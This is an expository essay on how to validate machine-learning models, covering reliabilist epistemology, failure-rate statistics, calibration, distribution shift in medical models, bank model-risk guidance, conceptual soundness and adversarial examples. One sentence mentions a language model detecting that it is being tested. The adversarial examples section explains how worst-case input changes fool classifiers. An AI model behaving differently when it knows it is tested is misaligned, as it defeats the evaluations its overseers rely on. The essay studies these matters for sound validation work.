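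Under a more recent definition in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), a person is justified in accepting an output as adequate for a task if and only if the process behind it is reliable for that task. "Adequate" mainly means accurate, but when the stakes are high it also covers how the process handles uncertainty and whether people use it within its intended scope.

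Under Goldman's theory, a process must be reliable, but people need not show that it is. This is little help to a validator, who has to find out whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore add that anyone who claims a method shows a simulation to be reliable must have reasons to trust that method. These reasons can form a long chain. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may depend on a random number generator, and if the generator's numbers are not random, the results are worthless. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

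They list four sources of evidence: checking the program against its mathematics and against the world, testing whether a result depends on a questionable simplification, the history of similar programs, and expert judgement. They consider expert judgement weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and tolerance of changed conditions. The second covers how well the program implements the concepts and theories of its field. The third is social, and includes clinical trials, replication and public debate.

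One of Durán's examples shows how much the theory requires beyond a good score. In 2016 two researchers claimed that a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán denies that the network was reliable, because its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and nothing in its design reflected any theory of why people commit crimes.

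This verdict is sensible, but it makes computational reliabilism less of an alternative to understanding a model than it first appears. A validator can often judge whether the inputs and recorded outcomes suit the task without opening the model. Judging whether the model combines those inputs sensibly is harder from outside, as the pneumonia researchers found. A reliabilist who insists on the second type of indicator may therefore have to look inside the model.

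### The argument from medicine

Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine has long accepted treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although its mechanism remains uncertain. London also warns that plausible theories about mechanisms have misled doctors. Insisting on explainable models, he argues, could therefore mean giving up accuracy for a false sense of understanding. He recommends that regulators require evidence that a model is accurate for a specific use, and discourage other uses.

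London's argument shows that doctors can reasonably use something without knowing how it works. It gives less support to relying on a test score, because the evidence for a drug usually differs in kind. A drug trial measures the effect of using the drug by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. A held-out test measures only how well predictions match past outcomes, so the pneumonia network could do well on such a test and still harm asthmatics once doctors used it. The closest equivalent to a drug trial is the comparison that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997, between clinicians with the model and clinicians without it.

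Drugs are also more stable than models from one hospital to the next. Aspirin acts on human biology, which varies little between hospitals, while a model that reads hospital records also depends on how each hospital tests patients, treats them and keeps its records.

### What test data can prove

Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

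(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect result would occur less than one time in twenty.

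A test with 3,000 successes and no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. That rate is an upper limit rather than a prediction, and the true number of failures could be zero. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

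The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases to come. If a test uses a hundred scans from each of 30 patients, the 3,000 trials are not independent, because a model that misreads one scan of a patient will probably misread the others. The trials may also differ from later cases in a way that the tester cannot see, as when a language model detects that it is being tested.

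The calculation also treats all failures alike. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop calling a model reliable, even if it barely changes the failure rate. Durán illustrates this with a face recognition system that is almost always right but places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. In reply, Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. If the system makes the same mistake when somebody runs it again, the mistake is probably systematic, and the evidence for its reliability needs revising. If it does not, the mistake may have been random.

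Few of the errors that learned models make are excusable under Durán's test, because a model that always returns the same output for the same input will repeat almost any mistake, however rare such mistakes are. A more practical answer to Humphreys is to write a separate contract for serious errors and test the model against it separately. By the rule of three, a limit of one wrongful identification in 100,000 would require about 300,000 suitable trials with no such error.

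### Knowing when the model is unsure

A doctor cannot tell from an overall failure rate how much to rely on a particular output. Probabilities can help if they are *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the model predicts. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk of death, about 10% die. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients.

| Predicted risk of death | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed |
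|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 29 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 50 |

This model is well calibrated for the patients it rates at 2% or 10%, but it overestimates the risk for those it rates at 40%, of whom only 25% died. The AUC would not reveal this error, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Changing every 40% to 25% would correct the probabilities without changing the AUC.

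Calibration alone is not enough. A model that gave all 14,199 pneumonia patients an 11% risk would have been well calibrated, since about 11% of them died, but it could not have helped anyone decide whom to admit. Predictions can also stop being calibrated once people act on them, as they probably would for asthmatics sent home.

A model that can recognise uncertain cases can also *abstain*, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a person. For example, a model might make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 10%. If it abstains on the 200 cases where it is least confident, and those include 70 of the errors, it makes 30 errors in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls to under 4%. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, those 200 cases would include only about 20 errors, and the rate would stay at about 10%.

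People can also decide in advance when a model should not answer. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory whose voice comparison tool may be used only on recordings that meet length and language requirements and in which the voice is not strongly disguised. Such rules can prevent confident errors, but only in cases that someone has foreseen.

### Which cases count

A failure rate describes a group of cases, and one patient belongs to many groups. A 40-year-old woman with pneumonia and asthma is a pneumonia patient, a patient under 50 and an asthmatic, and a model may have a different failure rate for each group. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these groups the *reference class* problem. Reliabilists face a version of it, because whether a process is reliable depends on which uses of it count.

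Buijsman (2024), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers an AI system that is reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs. He argues against measuring reliability over all possible inputs. This seems right, since a pneumonia model's answers about healthy toddlers have no bearing on whether to believe its answers about elderly patients. He also argues that describing the process more finely does not solve the problem.

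A narrower group is more relevant to the patient but provides less evidence. If a model made no errors on 3,000 patients, 30 of whom had asthma, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.1% for patients in general but about 10% for asthmatics. Narrowing the group further, to asthmatic women under 50, might leave three patients and almost no evidence.

The reliabilist can reply that the contract specifies which cases count. A hospital that wants to use the model for asthmatics should say so and collect enough cases to test whether the model is reliable for them. Ferrario and colleagues likewise ask for separate error rates for the groups that matter in practice.

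This works for groups that somebody thinks to name. Durán discusses NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged one woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, and nobody had thought to test it on pet owners. Durán suggests that doctors and researchers should check such serious outputs against the patient's history. That might have protected her, but it would not have revealed the flaw in advance.

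### When conditions change

A record of success also loses value when conditions change. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The change can be hard to identify even when researchers control the data. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a model that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It could not do this for galaxies from a different simulation program, and researchers could not easily tell why because the model was opaque.

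The best-known medical example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

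Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Differences in patients and care practices may explain part of the gap between Michigan's results and Epic's, but the two also defined sepsis differently, so the gap is not due to distribution shift alone.

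The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had since revised the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the original version did little better than guessing on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order this test when they suspect a serious infection, so some of the model's apparent skill may have come from signs in the records that doctors were already worried.

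Durán answers the problem of changed conditions with *conditional reliability*. A face recognition system that is reliable for uncovered faces remains useful for them when some people start wearing surgical masks, but its users should suspend their confidence in it for masked faces until the masks come off or the developer adapts the system. This is reasonable, but it works only if users notice the change. Masks are easy to see, but the weakness of the sepsis model at Michigan became clear only when researchers compared its alerts with what happened to the patients. Hospitals that want to use this approach therefore have to test models locally and keep monitoring them.

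### Equal scores, different models

Two models can have the same test score and still behave differently outside the test. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues at Google call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many settings of the parameters fit the training data about equally well, so the data and training procedure do not determine a single model. The model a developer gets can depend on the random numbers used to start training.

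To show this, the researchers trained 50 image networks that differed only in those random numbers. The networks performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, tests on deliberately altered or unusual cases. When they made the photographs blocky, the average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The fall in accuracy is an effect of distribution shift, but the wider spread shows that the researchers could not have told from the ordinary test which networks would cope best.

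They found a similar pattern in networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Ten networks performed about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A hospital with such cameras could have received a better or a worse network by chance, and it could not have told which from the standard test score.

A reliabilist can reply that the evidence applies to an individual model, not to the procedure that produced it. Each network would need its own stress tests, and a model's record would not automatically apply to a retrained version. This answers the objection for any difference that somebody tests, but stress tests cover only the conditions that people have thought of.

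### From a reliable output to a decision

A good record can justify the claim that this version of the model probably fails no more often than a stated rate on cases like those in the record. Applying that claim to new cases assumes that they come from the same distribution, including the same relationship between inputs and outcomes. More test cases from the same source make the estimate more precise but do not support this assumption. Support has to come from knowing how the data arose, testing the model where it will be used, or checking its results by other methods. Doboszewski and Elder would trust opaque models in black hole imaging only where such independent checks exist.

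The record must also cover whatever produces the final decision. If doctors use a model as advice, Ferrario and colleagues argue, patients should care about how reliable the doctor and the model are together. A careful doctor may make good use of a mediocre model, and even a good model does not guarantee that the team will perform better. They cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did no better, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

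Even a justified belief in a model's output may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that reliably detects when a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, to prevent a dangerous infection. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could accept the prediction and believe they were putting the baby's safety first.

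## Conceptual soundness: whether a model uses appropriate features

A model's record of reliability supports conclusions only about cases like those in the record. To judge how the model will behave on other cases, people can look at what its outputs depend on. A model that recognises pneumonia by cloudy patches in the lungs will probably work in another hospital, while one that recognises it by the lettering in the corner of the X-ray probably will not. Bank supervisors and machine-learning researchers both use the term *conceptual soundness* for what such an inspection should establish, but they mean different things by it.

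### What bank supervisors mean

In April 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on the risks of using models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance applies to any quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates, so it covers traditional statistical formulas as well as learned models.

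The 2017 version, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three core elements:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness examines how the developers designed and built the model, and their evidence for doing it that way.
- Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as products, customers and markets change.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

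To assess conceptual soundness, validators review the evidence for the methods and variables the developers selected. They check that the developers' judgement agrees with published research and sound industry practice, and they compare the model with alternative theories. They also check whether the data represent the bank's own customers. Developers must identify and justify any proxy, meaning a quantity that stands in for another.

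For example, a credit model might use the ratio of an applicant's debts to their income. A validator would expect a reason for including it, perhaps that people with large debts have less to spare when they lose work, and evidence from past loans. They would also vary the ratio to check that the predicted risk rises with it. If the risk fell instead, someone would have to find out why, as the pneumonia team did with asthma.

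Outcomes analysis cannot replace this work, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. The agencies also observe that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good economic times, when the data contain little evidence of how borrowers behave in bad times. A mortgage model built during a boom could have an excellent record and still rely on the unjustified assumption that house prices never fall.

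### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three elements but changes much of the surrounding guidance.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of conceptual soundness | Support for methods and variables, consistent with published research and industry practice | Documented design, construction and testing; a review of theory for some models, and other assessments where these are more practical |
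| Regular review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Reasons for use before validation | Scarce data or other limitations | Circumstances such as an urgent business need |
| Typical wording | "Banks should" | "Sound practice involves" |

The agencies' two examples of the other assessments are interpretability measures, which describe how a model arrives at its outputs, and benchmarking, which compares the model with other models. Accepting such assessments is a concession to learned models, because no published theory explains why a neural network with thousands of weights should have those particular weights. A validator who insisted on theory would have to reject nearly all such networks.

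Benchmarking is a weak substitute. In 2011 the agencies classed it as part of ongoing monitoring and warned that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank false comfort. Two models fitted to the same data can share a flaw, as the rule system and the neural network in the pneumonia project probably did, so their agreement is not evidence that a pattern is safe to use. Interpretability measures could expose such a flaw if they describe the model correctly.

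The agencies want somebody with the power to change a model to examine it critically, which they call *effective challenge*. In 2011 they wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a model's launch has little incentive to find fault with it, and one whose reports the managers ignore has no influence. The people who use a model rarely object to outputs that benefit them. A loan officer whose pay depends on the number of loans, for example, is probably quicker to complain about puzzling refusals than about puzzling approvals. In their 2026 guidance the agencies still ask for expertise, independence and standing, but they add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its departments.

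How much challenge a model should receive depends on its *materiality*. Under the 2026 guidance, this combines the model's purpose with its exposure, which is how much its outputs matter to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure exposure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks count as riskier. For an immaterial model, the bank may need to do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

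Materiality in this sense measures what is at stake for the bank. The Federal Reserve letter defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. A model that decides on a few hundred small loans may be immaterial to a large bank, yet a refusal could leave an applicant without a car and the job that depends on it. Someone who cares about the applicants would need a reason other than materiality to examine that model closely.

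Both versions allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In 2011 the agencies meant cases where validation was not feasible, for instance because a new product had produced too little data. The bank was to record this, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. The newer text also expects the bank to inform people and to consider controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. However, its example of a reason for early use is an urgent business need, which can arise even when validation is feasible. A manager who wants to launch quickly will find this easier to invoke than a lack of data.

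The agencies say that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They may still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

They also left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. SR 26-2 therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that answers customers. The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which also creates no enforceable standards. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI, the OCC recognises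 that conventional validation may be insufficient for systems that change often or give different answers to similar prompts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that one factor the framework scores is whether a bank can trace an output to a reason good enough to meet its legal duties, such as sending a notice to a rejected loan applicant.

### What machine-learning researchers mean

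Datta and colleagues define conceptual soundness as the extent to which a model uses features appropriate to its task. They presented the idea in December 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, together with TruLens, their software for explaining neural networks. The event's page, Truera's *neurips demo 2021* (2021), shows that two of them had founded Truera, a company that sells explanation tools. They therefore had a commercial interest in the view that assessing a model requires explaining it, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it.

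Datta and colleagues open with an example that compares two image models. Model 1 gives the labels "dog" and "dog", and model 2 gives the labels "dog" and "cat". They describe model 1 as not conceptually sound and model 2 as sound.

The labels alone cannot justify this verdict, because a label can be right or wrong whether or not the model is sound. Justifying it also requires knowing which features the model uses, as an invented version of the example shows. Suppose that nearly all the dogs in the training photographs are on grass and nearly all the cats are indoors. Model 1 has learned to answer "dog" whenever it detects grass, and model 2 has learned the shapes of the animals' faces. Both then receive a photograph of a dog on a lawn and one of a cat on a lawn. Model 2 labels both animals correctly, while model 1 labels both "dog".

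Model 1 might still score higher on an ordinary test. If 980 of 1,000 test photographs show dogs on grass or cats indoors, model 1 gets those right and the other 20 wrong, so it scores 98%. If model 2 misclassifies 30 photographs because the faces are blurred, it scores 97%. A developer who looked only at the scores would choose model 1, even though it misclassifies every cat in a garden.

The photograph of the cat on the lawn reveals the problem, but only because somebody thought to include it. An explanation of model 1's answers could have revealed it from the dog photograph alone, by showing that the answer "dog" depended on the grass. Datta and colleagues therefore propose using accurate explanations to assess soundness. They separately claim that a sound model must withstand very small changes to its input.

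### How the two meanings differ

Supervisors use "conceptual soundness" to mean the quality of a model's design and of the evidence supporting it, and they look mainly at what the developers did and why. Datta and colleagues use it to mean a property of the finished model, regardless of what its developers intended or documented.

When developers choose every variable by hand, they know which features the model can use. A bank that puts debt, income and payment history into a logistic regression can also read off the weight of each. An image network receives only the brightness and colour of each pixel and forms its own features during training. If it learns to use grass as a feature, no document justifies that choice, because no developer made it.

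A model can therefore be sound in one sense and unsound in the other. A team might gather representative data, follow published methods, document everything and still end up with a network that relies on grass. Another team might use undocumented trial and error and end up with a network that relies on the animals' faces. Supervisors would have good reason to reject the second network until somebody produced evidence for it, even though it would already be sound in Datta and colleagues' sense.

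Their definition also has a gap that the supervisors' approach partly fills. A model that treats asthma as protective literally satisfies the definition, because asthma is relevant to pneumonia. The definition needs to cover how a model uses its features as well as which ones it uses. Under SR 11-7, validators were to analyse how each choice of variable affected the outputs, which could have caught the error.

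Developers sometimes offer evidence for one meaning as proof of the other. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) claims to demonstrate the conceptual soundness of its fraud detection models under SR 11-7. Its evidence is an *ablation*, a test that removes features to see how performance changes. Removing the group of features that the attribution method ranked highest lowered the AUC by 0.029, and the paper concludes that these features are "causally consistent" with fraud.

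The fall in AUC shows only that the features helped to predict fraud in that data. Grass would pass the same test, because model 1's score would fall sharply without it. A validator following SR 11-7 would also have asked why those features should indicate fraud and whether the data resembled the bank's own transactions. Even the ranking is uncertain, because for one of the networks, two ways of computing the attributions had a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

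### Three readings of "appropriate"

The word "appropriate" in Datta and colleagues' definition can mean at least three things. A feature might be appropriate because it is causally relevant to the outcome, because its relation to the outcome is stable across settings, or because the people using the model are permitted to use that feature. A feature that is appropriate in one sense is often appropriate in the others, but not always.

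A well-known failure from the COVID-19 pandemic illustrates the first two. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, using public collections like those used to train many published models. The images of infected patients mostly came from different sources than the images of other patients. The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

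The researchers then examined which features the networks used. Feature attributions highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters look different in different hospitals, so they helped to identify where an image came from, and in the training data the source was almost enough to predict the diagnosis. Swapping the letters between images changed the networks' outputs. The position of the patients' shoulders also affected the outputs.

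On the *causal* reading, a feature is appropriate if it helps cause the outcome or results from it. Cloudy patches in the lungs qualify because the infection produces them, but the style of a letter does not, since it was linked to COVID-19 only by how researchers combined sources when they assembled the collections.

Shoulder position is harder to classify. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, so a severe infection can affect how a patient is positioned. This effect depends on a decision by hospital staff, just as the link between asthma and survival depended on intensive care. The causal reading therefore needs a rule for which routes from cause to effect count. Only routes through the patient's body should count for a model meant to recognise the disease itself, but a model meant to predict how busy the intensive care unit will be could reasonably use the staff's decisions too.

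On the *stability* reading, a feature is appropriate if it predicts the outcome equally well wherever people will use the model. A validator can test this without any theory, by trying the model in several hospitals. The COVID-19 networks failed such a test. Passing it would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because some shortcuts also work in new hospitals, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee point out. If every hospital in the test X-rays its sickest patients in bed, a network that relies on the patient's position will look stable until it is used in a clinic where all patients stand for their X-rays.

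Whether to trust a model in new conditions ultimately depends on whether the link between its features and the outcome is stable, and a feature's causal relevance is evidence that it is. Infected lungs will probably still produce cloudy patches in untested hospitals, but there is no comparable reason to expect a style of lettering to still correlate with the disease.

Under the *permission* reading, a feature is appropriate if law and ethics allow the model to use it. American health insurers, for example, may not use genetic test results to set premiums, even though a gene can cause disease regardless of which hospital treats the patient. This reading cannot replace the others, because no law forbids a network from using the letters on an X-ray, as in the COVID-19 case.

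All three readings matter for a credit model that uses an applicant's postcode. Two applicants might have the same income, debts and payment history, but one lives in a district where 4% of borrowers default and the other in a district where 8% do because a factory there has closed. A developer could try to justify using the postcode because it is a proxy for the local job market, which causes missed payments even though the postcode itself does not. The relation between postcode and default might hold for years and then disappear when a new employer arrives.

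A causally relevant feature may still be impermissible. American law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, and because many American cities remain segregated, a postcode can carry much of the same information. The local unemployment rate is more causally relevant than the postcode and could predict defaults accurately in every city, but it would still be associated with race. Better measurements of the model would not settle whether a lender may use it, which is a question for lawyers and legislators.

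A validator who calls a feature "appropriate" should therefore say in which sense. Validators can do this with the contracts described earlier, using one for performance in each new setting and another for the information that must not influence a decision.

### Features that experts have missed

The main objection to judging models by their features is that it penalises discovery. People decide which features are appropriate from what they already know, but a learned model may be useful because it finds patterns they don't know. If validators accept only features that agree with published research, they will judge a model unsound when it uses a real pattern that researchers haven't yet found.

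Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network correctly identified the patient's recorded sex in 86.5% of UK Biobank test photographs, with an AUC of 0.93.

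The network has little practical value because a doctor seldom needs a photograph to learn a patient's sex. It matters to this debate because its predictions could be checked against the patients' records. The network was plainly detecting something that the experts could not identify. If the task had been to predict a disease, a validator who required a familiar feature would have rejected the network.

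However, similar success on the COVID-19 images came from lettering in the images, so a high score with no known basis can reflect either a discovery or a shortcut. Experts' surprise does not show which it is. The best reply to the objection is that an unfamiliar feature is a reason for more tests, not for rejection.

Korot and colleagues did one such test on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital. The network's accuracy fell to 78.6%, still well above chance, so it had not relied only on peculiarities of the UK Biobank photographs. Accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision. The researchers took this as a sign that the network drew on the fovea. This is plausible, but patients with diseased eyes may also differ from the others in age or in the quality of their photographs.

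Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) went further in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*. They trained their own network to recognise sex from retinal photographs and studied pictures that highlighted what seemed to influence it. They used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ, then tested the hypotheses on photographs they had not used to form them. Nine of the differences were statistically significant, and five of those held up when tested again on another set of photographs. Male eyes had, for example, a greater total length of blood vessels and a darker region around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

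The researchers then taught these differences, which had been unfamiliar to experts, to 26 ophthalmologists. The doctors did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex before the training, and significantly better afterwards.

This is strong evidence that retinas contain visible information about sex. It is weaker evidence about what the network used, because the network might have relied on other differences that nobody wrote down. Nine of the 14 hypotheses failed at some stage, even though the researchers had drawn them all from explanations of a network that worked. Someone who looks at a highlighted image and decides that it makes sense has only reached the first stage of the researchers' procedure.

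The reply to the objection is weaker when a feature has no simple description. A network might combine hundreds of faint patterns, none of which a doctor could learn to see. Validators could still test whether its performance is stable across new hospitals and different cameras, but they would lack the assurance that a causal account gives about settings they haven't tested. London's warning that plausible theories have misled doctors is also a reason not to be too strict, because doctors may trust a familiar feature on the basis of a mistaken theory.

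In the meantime, the use of an unexplained model should depend on the stakes and on how quickly errors would be discovered. A hospital could use one to suggest which patients to examine first if a doctor will examine all of them the same day. It should be slower to use the model to decide who goes without an examination, since errors about those patients might never be discovered. Following the supervisors' approach to models used before validation is complete, the hospital would limit the model's use and relax those limits as evidence arrives.

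The retinal network also complicates the permission reading. A hospital might remove patients' sex from a model's data so that it cannot influence the model's decisions. If the data include retinal photographs, the model could still infer sex from them, using features that no doctor would have known to remove.

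## Whether a sound model must withstand small changes to its input

Datta and colleagues hold that a model must withstand *adversarial examples*, inputs slightly altered to make it answer wrongly, to be conceptually sound. For example, an altered photograph of a dog may look the same as the original, yet a network labels it "ship". If they are right, a validator could prove some models unsound by finding one tiny change that alters the answer, without deciding which features are appropriate.

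### What local robustness requires

*Robustness* here means keeping the same prediction when the input changes by a small bounded amount. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, define it for one input at a time. A model F is *locally robust* at an input x, for a distance ε (epsilon), if for every input x′:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′)

The left side is the distance between the two inputs. For images, researchers often measure this distance as the largest change to any single pixel. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε = 0.01 means each pixel can change by up to 0.01. Other researchers use straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the pixels.

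Small changes to an input can matter because a model may add up thousands of them. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01, sums the results, subtracts a constant, and labels the image "dog" if the score is above zero. Lowering one pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by only 0.0001, but lowering all of them by 0.01 lowers it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. A photograph that scored 0.4 would then score −0.6 and lose the label "dog", although each pixel changed by less than three of the 255 steps in a typical digital image.

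Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule that if each of n pixels can change by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the worst change shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift can therefore grow with the number of pixels. They tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

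Random changes do far less damage because they mostly cancel out. If each of the 10,000 pixels moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.01 instead of 1. Testing a model on noisy photographs is therefore a poor way to assess its local robustness, and testers have to search for the worst change instead.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that lead to adversarial examples. The sum above shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain what happens in deep networks.

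### The argument for necessity

The case for Datta and colleagues' claim can be set out in four premises:

1. A sound model uses only appropriate features.
2. A change that no person can see alters no appropriate feature.
3. A model's prediction changes only if some feature it uses changes.
4. A change that no person can see altered this model's prediction.

It follows that the model used an inappropriate feature and is not sound.

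A search can establish that an invisible change altered the prediction, and a prediction depends, almost by definition, on the features the model uses. The requirement that a sound model use *only* appropriate features is more doubtful. It is stricter than Datta and colleagues' definition, which treats soundness as a matter of degree. A network might recognise dogs almost entirely by their faces and only rarely be affected by background pixels. An adversarial example would expose this fault without showing how much it matters.

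The premise about invisible changes has a more serious problem, because it depends on features being either present or absent. The darkness of a patch on an X-ray is an appropriate feature for detecting pneumonia, and lowering every pixel by 0.01 alters it slightly. In the linear example, all 10,000 pixels could belong to the dog's face. The model would then use only appropriate features and still fail because of how it combined them, which is a different fault from the one described in the argument.

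### Predictive patterns that nobody can see

The premise also assumes that a pattern too faint for people to see should not affect the answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenge this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right answer, and robust if that correlation holds under the worst small change to the input. They argue that ordinary photographs contain many useful features that are not robust, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the answer.

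To test this, they took the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and chose a new class for each. They altered each photograph very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, and then changed its label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on the unaltered test photographs with their correct labels. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

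| Labels in the training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. If every dog in the training data is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will wrongly call the dogs in the test "cats". A network could reach the 43.7% in the last row only by using the faint patterns that the alterations introduced, and these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of the right class.

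The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify well, so some fragility is apparently just a defect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the patterns should count as real features, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled images.

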